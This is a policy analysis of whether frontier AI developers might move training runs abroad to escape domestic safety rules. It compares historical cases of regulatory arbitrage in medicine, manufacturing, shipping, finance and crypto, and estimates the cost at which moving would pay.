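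A 2017 paper by Zhang's team showed that little of the work had taken place in Mexico. The team had carried out the mitochondrial replacement and created the embryo in New York, then sent it to Mexico for transfer to the mother's womb. The arrangement resembles a training run split between California and Abu Dhabi, because moving one easily moved part of the work changed how the rest looked legally.

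The FDA rejected the distinction. In an August 2017 letter, it told Zhang that he could not legally do this kind of research on patients in the United States or export the embryos. It also objected that his company was still marketing the technique. The FDA threatened further action but does not appear to have imposed a penalty. Zhang's company later formed a joint venture with a clinic in Kyiv, where doctors could do all of the work. Although the FDA could regulate the New York laboratory, it could not stop patients from traveling to a foreign one.

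### Stem cell scientists after 2001

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but many would have had to buy separate equipment because they could not use federally funded laboratories for that work.

Some prominent scientists did leave. In July 2001, while researchers were still waiting for Bush's decision, Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, announced that he was moving to Cambridge, England. Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, a married couple who studied cancer genetics at a federal institute, moved to Singapore in 2006, partly because of limits on stem cell research. They returned to the United States in 2011.

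No full count of departures appears to exist, and press accounts tended to repeat the same few names. Aaron Levine surveyed American stem cell scientists for a 2006 article in *Nature Biotechnology* and found that they received more job offers from abroad than researchers in less contentious fields. Other countries were clearly recruiting them, but job offers don't show how many scientists left.

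Publications give a better picture of how the field responded. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) found that American research output on human embryonic stem cells fell 35% to 40% below what would have been expected without the policy, mostly between 2001 and 2003. American scientists at elite universities or with foreign partners then led a recovery. Many researchers could therefore keep their jobs at home and work with someone abroad.

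States also gave scientists a reason to stay. California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004, which made San Diego a realistic alternative to Singapore for scientists unhappy with the federal limits. President Obama lifted those limits in March 2009.

### What made research mobile

The table compares the five cases on three conditions that make research easier to move and on whether a domestic rule drove the work abroad.

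| Case | Who had to travel or relocate | Equipment | Need for the home country | Did a home rule drive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | Almost nobody, since the partner was local | Already there | US grants | Disputed, and unlikely for the original choice |
| Drug trials | Few people, since local doctors ran the sites | Hospitals already there | The US drug market | Mostly not |
| St Kitts | One scientist, some helpers and 20 participants | Vaccine and syringes | None for the trial, but US approval for later sales | Almost certainly |
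| Mexico | One medical team and the mother | A fertility clinic | None | Yes |
| Stem cells | A scientist, and sometimes a research group | An ordinary laboratory | None | For a few people |

The St Kitts and Mexico cases were possible because the teams were small, so Halford and Zhang did not have to persuade hundreds of colleagues to emigrate. A frontier developer employs far more people. It can leave them in San Francisco, but it then remains subject to American law, just as Zhang remained subject to the FDA because his laboratory was in New York.

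Halford and Zhang also needed little equipment. A frontier cluster costs billions of dollars, and nobody can move one to an island for a few months. A developer can avoid the construction cost by renting, as Chinese companies did in Southeast Asia, but only where someone has already built a large enough data center. Modifying a published model is much more like the St Kitts trial, since a few people can do it almost anywhere with a modest number of rented chips.

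The need to sell at home had the strongest effect on behavior. Companies that wanted American customers had to meet the FDA's standards even for trials abroad, and Rational Vaccines returned to the normal process when it wanted to sell a vaccine. Zhang's patients needed only the treatment itself, so he needed no later approval from the FDA. Large AI developers are closer to the drug companies, because they need American and European customers to fund their next models.

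Internal deployment is the main exception, because the San Francisco firm could use a model trained in Abu Dhabi for its own research without selling a product. California might not learn of the model until the firm sent its next summary of internal risks. Similarly, Halford's university learned of his trial only after it had ended, and the FDA sent Zhang its letter when the child was already 16 months old.

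## What happened when regulated production and finance moved abroad?

Stricter environmental rules have pushed some factories abroad, but most studies find that only a small share of production moved. Shipowners and banks moved far more of their business, because they could change which law applied to them by changing a registration or a contract. Governments regained some control by inspecting ships in port, regulating subsidiaries through their parent companies, and prosecuting firms that served residents without permission.

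### Pollution havens

In the early 1990s, critics of the North American Free Trade Agreement predicted that dirty industries would leave the United States and Canada for Mexico. *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor 2004) separates two claims that researchers have sometimes confused. A pollution haven effect occurs if stricter environmental rules reduce a country's exports of dirty goods or increase its imports of them. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that when trade barriers fall, dirty industries will move from countries with strict rules to countries with lax ones. This would require the difference in rules to outweigh wages, raw materials and everything else that influences where companies build.

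The effect can therefore be real even if the hypothesis is false. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) found roughly this in American trade with Mexico and Canada. It covered about 130 manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986, when the cost of controlling pollution was rising fast in the United States. Americans tended to buy relatively clean goods from Mexico and dirty ones from Canada, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But net imports from both countries grew most in the sectors whose pollution control costs had risen most. For the average sector, the rise in those costs explained an increase in net imports equal to about 10% of the growth in trade.

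The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. If the dirtiest factories in a sector close, the average pollution-control cost of the remaining ones falls, which can hide the effect. Levinson and Taylor tried to correct for this by predicting each sector's costs from conditions in the states where it was concentrated, but their predictors failed one of the standard statistical checks. A simpler method produced an estimate for Mexico less than half as large.

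### Why heavy industry moves least

Averages also hide large differences between industries. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) examined 382 American industries between 1978 and 1992. It used three measures of how hard each industry would be to move: the cost of shipping its products, the value of its buildings relative to sales, and how closely its firms clustered. In an industry among the most mobile fifth on all three measures, a 10% rise in pollution costs went with a 3.2% rise in net imports. Among the least mobile fifth, net imports rose by only 0.4%.

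The cost of buildings explained most of the difference. The industries with the most to gain from leaving, those with the highest pollution costs, also tended to be the hardest to move. A cement maker, for example, has an expensive plant and a product that costs a lot to ship.

A frontier AI developer is like the cement maker only if it owns its data center. A developer that rents can transfer its model weights for almost nothing and train its next model elsewhere when its lease ends, if another site has enough free chips.

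### Europe's carbon market

Since 2005 the EU has required power stations and many factories to hold an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Industry has warned of carbon leakage, in which companies cut emissions in Europe by producing more elsewhere. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) looked for leakage within 1,122 multinationals, 261 of which had plants subject to the requirement. If there was leakage, Europe's share of a company's worldwide emissions should have fallen faster at those 261 companies than at the others.

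A study of the years 2007 to 2014 found no evidence that carbon pricing in Europe led companies to shift emissions to their operations elsewhere. For every 100 tons that a regulated company cut in Europe, the data rule out an increase of more than 14 tons in its operations elsewhere. The study could not detect production lost to rival companies, and carbon prices were low for most of the period. Energy-intensive industries exposed to foreign competition also received some of their emissions allowances for free. The research organization adelphi expects this protection to shrink as the EU lowers its cap on emissions.

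Other studies did find some movement. *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) reports that emissions from multinationals' African subsidiaries rose when the companies' European operations faced higher carbon prices. The companies also invested less in Europe, while their worldwide investment stayed the same. These results could be consistent with studies that found no movement, because a rise in Africa might be too small to show up in a company's worldwide emissions.

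German companies fit the pattern that Ederington and colleagues found. Nicolas Koch, who studied their foreign investments, told Clean Energy Wire that the carbon market had not led the "vast majority" of them to invest more outside the EU, and that the effect was particularly small in energy-intensive sectors. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, the firms that did invest more abroad had less capital tied up in plants.

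Companies cut back less than they said they might. In a survey of about 800 manufacturers in six European countries, regulated firms were more likely than others to say they would consider shrinking their European operations because of future carbon prices. But a later study of French manufacturers found that regulated firms cut their emissions by 8% to 12% without cutting jobs. AI developers' warnings about moving abroad deserve similar caution, although a low carbon price is a poor guide to how companies would respond to a very expensive rule.

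### Battery recycling in Mexico

Recyclers melt down old car batteries to recover the lead, which is especially dangerous to fetuses and young children. In January 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its limit on lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter. Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) traces the consequences in both countries.

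In the United States, lead levels at air monitors near plants that had exceeded the new limit fell by 44% relative to levels at monitors near plants that already met it. Of the 15 American battery recycling plants operating in 2007, 10 were still open at the end of 2014.

Some battery recycling moved to Mexico. American exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly level from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, while similar metal industries shrank slightly.

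To measure the effect on infants, Tanaka and colleagues compared mothers living within two miles of a Mexican plant with mothers living two to four miles away. The share of babies weighing under 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from 9.5% before the change. In hospitals run by the health ministry, which mainly serve poorer families, the share rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8%, even when the researchers compared mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. There was no clear change in private or other public hospitals.

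In 2013 a North American environmental commission also reported a surge in battery exports, but its director said it was hard to link the surge to Mexico's rules, according to EcoAméricas. The monthly trade figures make the link much more convincing, since exports took off within months of the new American limit. The evidence on health has one gap, because Mexico did not systematically measure lead in the air outside its capital. The study had to rely instead on timing and distance from the plants.

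Recycling moved partly because trucks can easily carry both the batteries and the lead. The savings may have been small. One estimate put the cost of meeting the new limit at $9.6 million a year for 14 plants. That is about $10 for each of the roughly one million tons of lead that American recyclers produced annually, when lead sold for around $2,000 a ton. Older plants may have faced much higher costs than this average. But a small saving may also have been enough, because Mexico already had recycling plants. Companies could also build new plants at home. In June 2009 the car parts maker Johnson Controls announced a recycling plant in South Carolina, the first new one in the United States in 20 years.

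Training on rented clusters has the same two features, because the model is easy to transport and somebody else has already built the data center. But while Americans who lived near a closed recycling plant got cleaner air, a dangerous model trained in Abu Dhabi could harm people in California as easily as one trained in California.

### Flags of convenience

A ship is mainly subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. In 1922 two American passenger liners switched to Panama's flag so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Other owners used Panama, and later Liberia, to avoid taxes, union wages and safety inspections. Reflagging is an especially clear case of regulatory arbitrage because the ship, its owner and its routes can all stay the same. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage.

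International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define one. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled in a case about the tanker *Saiga* that a weak link did not entitle other countries to refuse to recognize a ship's flag. Governments were therefore unlikely to stop owners from registering ships abroad by challenging the registrations.

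They had more success in their own ports. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of oil. Fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in Paris in 1982 to inspect foreign ships that entered their ports. Inspectors check every ship against the same international conventions and can detain it until the owner makes repairs. Ships detained repeatedly can lose access to the region's ports. The group also ranks flags by their ships' inspection records and checks ships under poorly ranked flags more often, which gives registries a reason to turn away dangerous ships.

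These inspections seem to work. The group detained nearly 10% of the ships it inspected in 2000 but about 3% to 4% in most years of the 2010s. Changes in how inspectors chose ships may explain part of the decline. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) followed individual ships through 4,080 Swedish inspections and found that an inspection reduced the number of defects at the next one by 63%.

The United States used its market to change how owners built ships. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, oil tankers needed double hulls to call at American ports, with a phase-in that ended in 2015. The law applied to ships under every flag, so owners could not avoid it by reflagging.

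Port inspections restored only part of the control that governments had lost. Shipowners kept most of their savings on taxes and wages, because inspectors mainly enforce safety, pollution and basic labor standards. Ships can also avoid strict ports. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil under obscure or false flags, and many never call at Western ports. Market rules largely miss AI models that a developer never releases, much as port inspections miss tankers that stay away.

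### Swaps without a guarantee

Banks found an even easier way to change which law applied to their swaps. A swap is a contract to exchange payments, such as fixed interest payments for variable ones. In 2008 the insurer AIG nearly collapsed, largely because of swaps that a unit operating mainly from London had sold with its American parent's guarantee. The US government committed about $182 billion to rescue AIG.

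The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required banks to put many swaps through clearinghouses, which stand between the two parties and collect collateral from both. It covered swap activity abroad only if it had a "direct and significant" connection with, or effect on, American commerce. In July 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, interpreted this to mean that many of the rules would apply to a bank's foreign affiliate if an American parent guaranteed the affiliate's swaps.

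So the banks removed the guarantees. Reuters reported in August 2015 that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had done this by changing a few words in their contracts, and had shifted other trades to London affiliates. Trading volume in some American swap markets had fallen by 95% in less than two years. Employees in New York could still arrange the trades, and any losses would still reduce the American parent's profits.

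Without a guarantee, the parent could legally let its affiliate fail, but it might well choose to rescue it. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from investment funds it had sponsored onto its own books, although it had no legal duty to rescue them. Mandatory clearing began in the EU only in June 2016, more than three years after it began in the United States, though the banks' defenders could say that Europe had been preparing similar rules and that foreign customers wanted to avoid the American ones.

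Regulators responded in three ways:

- In November 2013, CFTC staff advised that US rules applied if employees in the United States regularly arranged, negotiated or executed an affiliate's swaps. The industry objected. The agency repeatedly postponed enforcement, and its staff withdrew the advice in 2020.
- In 2016 the CFTC extended its collateral rules for uncleared swaps to foreign swap dealers whose accounts an American parent includes in its own. For those rules, removing a guarantee no longer put an affiliate out of reach.
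- In 2020 the CFTC adopted a narrower test for several other rules. It exempted most subsidiaries of supervised banking groups, so few if any affiliates met it.

The accounting test is the most useful of these for AI. Legislators could make the San Francisco firm responsible for any training done by a company whose accounts it must consolidate with its own. Under American accounting standards, that can include a joint venture in which the firm owns only 49%, if the firm directs the venture's main activities and takes a significant share of its gains or losses. The firm could not easily manipulate the test, because its investors and lenders rely on the same accounts.

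### Binance

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange founded in China in 2017, tried to have no home regulator. It soon left China, put its holding company in the Cayman Islands and for years claimed to have no headquarters. In 2019 it announced that it would block Americans from its main exchange and opened a separate one for them. But according to US authorities, employees helped valuable American customers stay on the main exchange, for example by advising them to hide their location or register through a foreign company. Binance earned about $1.6 billion in profit from American users between 2017 and 2022.

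On November 21, 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering, licensing and sanctions, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. It accepted outside monitors and promised to leave the American market completely. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, lived in the UAE, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but flew to Seattle to plead guilty. He resigned and later served four months in prison.

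The prosecution shows that a country can charge a company that has no headquarters if the company serves the country's residents. But it came more than six years after Binance was founded, and President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. The case also depended heavily on Binance's secret American business. Prosecutors would have had much less to charge the company with if it had actually excluded Americans. It would likewise be harder to enforce American rules against an AI developer that gave up the American market.

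### Which remedies worked

The remedies that worked best regulated something the company could not afford to give up.

| Remedy | Example | Result | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on entering a market | Port inspections and double hulls | Safer ships under many flags, except those that avoid strict ports | The EU's AI Act |
| Rules for the parent company | Collateral rules for US banks' foreign affiliates | Removing a guarantee no longer avoided the rules | Partial, since US state laws count affiliates' revenue but may miss a subsidiary's own training run |
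| Control of a facility everyone must use | Dollar payments through New York | Large fines for foreign banks | Licenses for American chips, with almost no public safety conditions |
| Stricter rules in the host country | Mexico's rule for lead recyclers, in force from 2015 | Too recent for the health study to measure | None found in six host countries |

Dollar payments show how much power a shared facility can give a government. Most large international dollar payments pass through banks in New York. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money through them for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients in breach of American sanctions, and agreed to pay $8.9 billion. French officials pointed out that the payments had been legal in Europe. This power also gives other countries a reason to build alternatives, as Russia and China have done with payment systems and China is doing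 with chips.

Requiring compliance as a condition of market access has the closest counterpart in AI and the best record in other industries. Port inspectors can detain a ship before it sinks, but a regulator can't intervene similarly while an AI model is being trained unless some duties apply before the model is sold, as they do under the EU's AI Act.

A rule for the parent company would be more useful for a model that the San Francisco firm trains in Abu Dhabi and never releases. The CFTC's experience suggests that such a rule should depend on who controls the subsidiary and directs the work, rather than on whether the parent guarantees the subsidiary's obligations, because a company can quickly remove a guarantee.

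## How strict would a rule have to be before moving paid?

Publishing a safety framework and paying for yearly audits would probably cost a frontier developer less than $10 million a year, far too little to justify moving a large cluster. Waiting for permission to train, or giving up a valuable model, could cost billions. Moving could then pay, but only if the rule applied to domestic training alone.

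### The break-even test

Moving pays when:

r × B > M

- r is the share of the rule's burden that moving removes, from 0 to 1.
- B is the burden: the cost of complying, the cost of any delay and the value of any projects the rule forbids.
- M is the added cost of moving: extra spending on construction, security and taxes, plus lost time and lost sales.

If a rule costs a firm $100 million and moving would remove 80% of that, moving would pay only if it added less than $80 million in other costs.

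To put numbers on the test, assume the San Francisco firm is as large as Anthropic. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion a year at that rate. Investors were expected to value it at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion.

A firm that passes the test may still stay, because it has cheaper options. It can lobby against the rule, or break it and pay the fine. California's maximum fine is trivial for a firm of this size, while the EU's, at 3% of turnover, would be about $1.4 billion. Openly breaking the rule would also risk court orders and might drive customers away.

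### What it costs to move one gigawatt

A typical AI data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. M includes only the difference in cost between the two locations, because a firm that needs a new cluster has to spend most of this money wherever it builds. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70% to 80% of the total and cost about the same worldwide.

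*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, provides the best public estimate of that difference. It models a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries over 12 years, accounting for construction, power, taxes, revenue and the time it takes to start operating. In the United States, the data center would be worth about $10 billion to its owner.

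In peacetime, a data center would be worth 3.5% more in the UAE than in the United States, largely because it could open about two months sooner. A short war in the region would make the UAE one worth 1.7% less than the American one, because of a six-month delay, war insurance and shipping problems. A prolonged war would make it worth 7.8% less.

For one gigawatt, multiplying by ten gives three values of M:

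- Peace: a saving of $3.5 billion.
- Short war: a cost of $1.7 billion.
- Prolonged war: a cost of $7.8 billion.

Iran's strikes in March 2026 make the two war scenarios more realistic than the first. The multiplication assumes that costs and delays grow in proportion to size. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. Waiting three extra months for an export license would add about $1.8 billion, and President Trump's threatened tax would add an unknown amount.

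Abandoning an existing cluster would cost much more. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, and that 70% of that value is non-cancellable. A firm in that position would have to keep paying for its American chips. It could use them to serve customers, but it would then be adding a foreign cluster instead of replacing a domestic one.

### What compliance costs

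The lowest official figure is for the lapsed BIS reporting rule. An estimate in the Federal Register said the rule would have taken each of 15 companies about 333 hours a year. That comes to about $33,000 at $100.61 an hour, the rate California used for lawyers in another cost estimate.

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, argues that such figures tend to be too low. Three business groups told BIS that it had underestimated the work, and the head of a payments company guessed that each developer would pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to estimate the hours, but their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140, too widely to settle the question.

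Testing costs more than reporting. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of meeting the strictest draft of the EU's model rules for a model trained with 10^26 operations: €644,000 for extra internal testing, €410,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total, about €1.4 million, was 0.07% of the investment in such a model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find low costs, but it assumed San Francisco salaries and five additional full-time staff.

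*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that the most basic level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the deepest several million dollars a year, though these estimates are very uncertain. New York will charge large developers a share of its cost of administering their disclosure statements, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. If the state spent $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million.

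*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites much higher estimates, that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 or add 17% to development costs. Those estimates are for AI systems in general, and the percentage makes little sense for frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections that a frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. Seventeen percent of $1 billion is $170 million, enough to employ about 350 safety researchers for a year at the highest cost per researcher in The Future Society's estimate.

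### Four kinds of rule

The table below applies the test to a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. It assumes that the rule covers only training in the United States, so r is 1. It adds up 12 years of costs without discounting later ones, which makes moving look somewhat better than it is. The other assumptions are:

- Framework: 333 hours of work a year at the low end. At the high end, the firm tests two models a year at The Future Society's price, with a euro worth $1.15.
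- Audit: about $470,000 a year at the low end, which is The Future Society's price for an outside evaluation of one model. The high end is a guess of $5 million, roughly ten times as much.
- Permission: one large training run a year on a cluster that costs $8.5 billion a year to own and operate, the central estimate in Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown*. At the low end, the firm waits one month with a tenth of its chips idle. At the high end, it waits three months with all of them idle.
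- Ban: nothing at the low end, because the firm planned no such model. At the high end, 5% of a $1.8 trillion valuation depends on models above the limit.

| Rule | Low burden | High burden | Does moving pay if M is $1.7 billion? | If M is $7.8 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | $0.4 million | $40 million | No | No |
| Yearly audit | $6 million | $60 million | No | No |
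| Permission before training | $0.9 billion | $26 billion | Only at the high burden | Only at the high burden |
| Ban above some capability | Near zero | $90 billion | Only at the high burden | Only at the high burden |

The results for frameworks and audits hold up well even if the estimates are poor. Rinehart cites a review in which Congress's auditors found that one federal agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million. But even if the high figures for frameworks and audits were both ten times too low, the corrected total would be only about $1 billion. In the short-war case, the rules would have to cost about $142 million a year to justify moving. A firm might reasonably worry more about revealing trade secrets than about staff time, and none of these estimates includes the cost of revealing them.

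Requiring permission is different because waiting can leave expensive chips idle. A one-gigawatt cluster costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $23 million a day. If every chip sat idle, a wait of six days a year would justify moving in the short-war case, and 28 days in the prolonged-war case. Discounting future costs at 10% a year would raise these thresholds to about 11 and 49 days.

A sensible firm would use its chips to answer customers' questions while it waited, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a cluster of this size could earn almost $2 billion a month. If only a tenth of the chips were idle, the break-even waits would be about two months and nine months. If the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, a three-month wait would also cost the firm about $1.2 billion in sales, or less if competitors had to wait too.

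Regulators could therefore reduce the incentive to leave by working quickly, for example by reviewing the firm's plans while it is still using the cluster for something else. Delaying the cluster's opening would do more damage. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a one-year delay costs about $5.4 billion per gigawatt and drops the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries.

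The burden of a ban is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what investors expect from models that don't exist yet. But even if only 0.5% of the firm's value depended on the forbidden models, the ban would cost $9 billion, more than moving would in the prolonged-war case. A ban like the one Sanders and Casar proposed could therefore push a firm abroad if it applied only within the United States.

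### Place, developer or sale

The table is based on the assumption that moving the cluster removes the rule's whole burden, which is true only if the rule depends on where training takes place.

| The rule applies to | r if only the cluster moves | What the firm would have to move or give up | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the US | 1 | The cluster | From a saving of $3.5 billion to a cost of $7.8 billion |
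| US developers, wherever they train | About 0 | Its seat, managers and probably researchers | Unknown, mainly from losing staff |
| Models sold in the US | 0 | Its American customers | About $144 billion over 12 years |

The figure for American customers assumes that they provide half of the firm's revenue, or about $23 billion a year. In the second quarter, Anthropic kept 52 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for computing. At that rate, leaving the American market would cost the firm $12 billion a year if its computing costs fell in line with sales.

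Even the ban's high burden of $90 billion would not justify giving up the firm's American customers. That would make sense only if at least 8% of the firm's value depended on the forbidden models and the firm had buyers for them elsewhere.

A rule for American developers falls somewhere in between. A firm would be very unlikely to move abroad to avoid a safety framework. Even on the high estimate, it would save $40 million over 12 years, or $40,000 for each person if it had to relocate 1,000 people. On the high estimate for a permission rule, it could offer each of them $26 million. Some would surely accept that, so a very strict rule for developers could push companies out even though a strict rule for clusters cannot.

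### When the firm is already building abroad

If the San Francisco firm has already decided to build in Abu Dhabi to get power or investment, the cost of the cluster is no longer part of M. The firm can escape a rule that covers only training in the United States by assigning its next training run to Abu Dhabi and serving its customers from Texas. M is then close to zero, so even a burden smaller than a week's wait for permission would justify moving the run.

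For now, the small capacity in Abu Dhabi limits how often a firm can move training there. But every new foreign cluster makes moving easier, so a legislature that plans to require permission cannot rely on construction costs to keep training at home.

If the rule applies to American developers wherever they train, r stays close to zero, and so does the gain from moving. The firm still has to write the same framework, hire the same auditor and wait for the same permission, and its chips sit idle during the wait whether they are in the Emirates or the United States. Even if looser procedures at the foreign site removed 5% of the high burden for frameworks and audits, the firm would save only about $400,000 a year on a cluster that costs $8.5 billion a year.

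The test assumes the firm obeys the law. If distance made a training run easier to hide, a dishonest firm could avoid the whole wait, but it would risk penalties if an employee or the data center's operator told the authorities.

### Weaker rules without a move

Governments may weaken their rules even if no firm would leave. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes governments competing with one another through their rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property, and companies sometimes trying to capture the process. Governments and companies then face a trade-off between the risk of regulatory arbitrage and the risk of fragmentation, in which every country has different rules.

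The break-even test helps explain why a government might give in to a threat to move. The firm knows roughly what moving would cost, but the government doesn't, so it may take an empty threat seriously. If officials saw a 5% chance that a rule would drive a $44 billion cluster out of their state, the expected loss would be $2.2 billion of investment. They might drop an audit requirement to avoid that loss, even though the audit would probably cost the firm only a few million dollars a year.

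New York lawmakers removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). This shows that lobbying worked, but not that legislators feared companies would leave. Illinois adopted an audit requirement soon afterwards, so competition between states has not pushed every law toward the weakest version.

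Business can also shift abroad without any company moving, as some production did under pollution rules. In its stock market prospectus, Anthropic warns that tighter regulation in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). Companies list even unlikely risks in these documents, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects this to happen. Rules that apply to sales reduce the problem at home, because foreign competitors have to meet them too, but they don't help American firms competing in other countries.

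Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect some governments to respond by forming clubs of countries with similar interests and common rules. A firm that moved from one member to another would still face the same duties, so r would be close to zero. They also expect differing national interests to hinder such agreements. Without common rules, a firm might need a separate audit in each country. Ten audits at $5 million each would cost $50 million a year, well below the $142 million that would justify moving.

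### How large markets export their standards

Competition between governments can also make rules stricter. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls one version of this the Brussels effect, in which companies that want European customers meet the EU's standards and often apply them worldwide, because running two versions of a product costs more. She argues that this works best for rules on consumer markets, because a company can't move its customers the way it can move its capital.

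Frontier training fits this theory well because a company would not want to do it twice. A separate model for Europe could cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, while The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost €1.4 million. If Europe provided a fifth of the San Francisco firm's revenue, leaving that market would cost the firm about $4.8 billion a year, after subtracting computing costs. The firm would almost certainly follow the EU's rules during its only training run, and Americans would get a model trained under those rules.

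Large American states can have a similar effect. New York and Illinois, for example, borrowed from California's law. But a common standard can also weaken a stricter law. When New York brought its act closer to California's, it narrowed the group of developers with additional duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The effect is weaker for duties that a company can meet in one market at a time. A company can switch off a feature for Europeans, as Apple did, without changing the product elsewhere. The effect is weaker still for models that a company keeps for internal use, because the EU cannot threaten to block sales of a model that isn't for sale.
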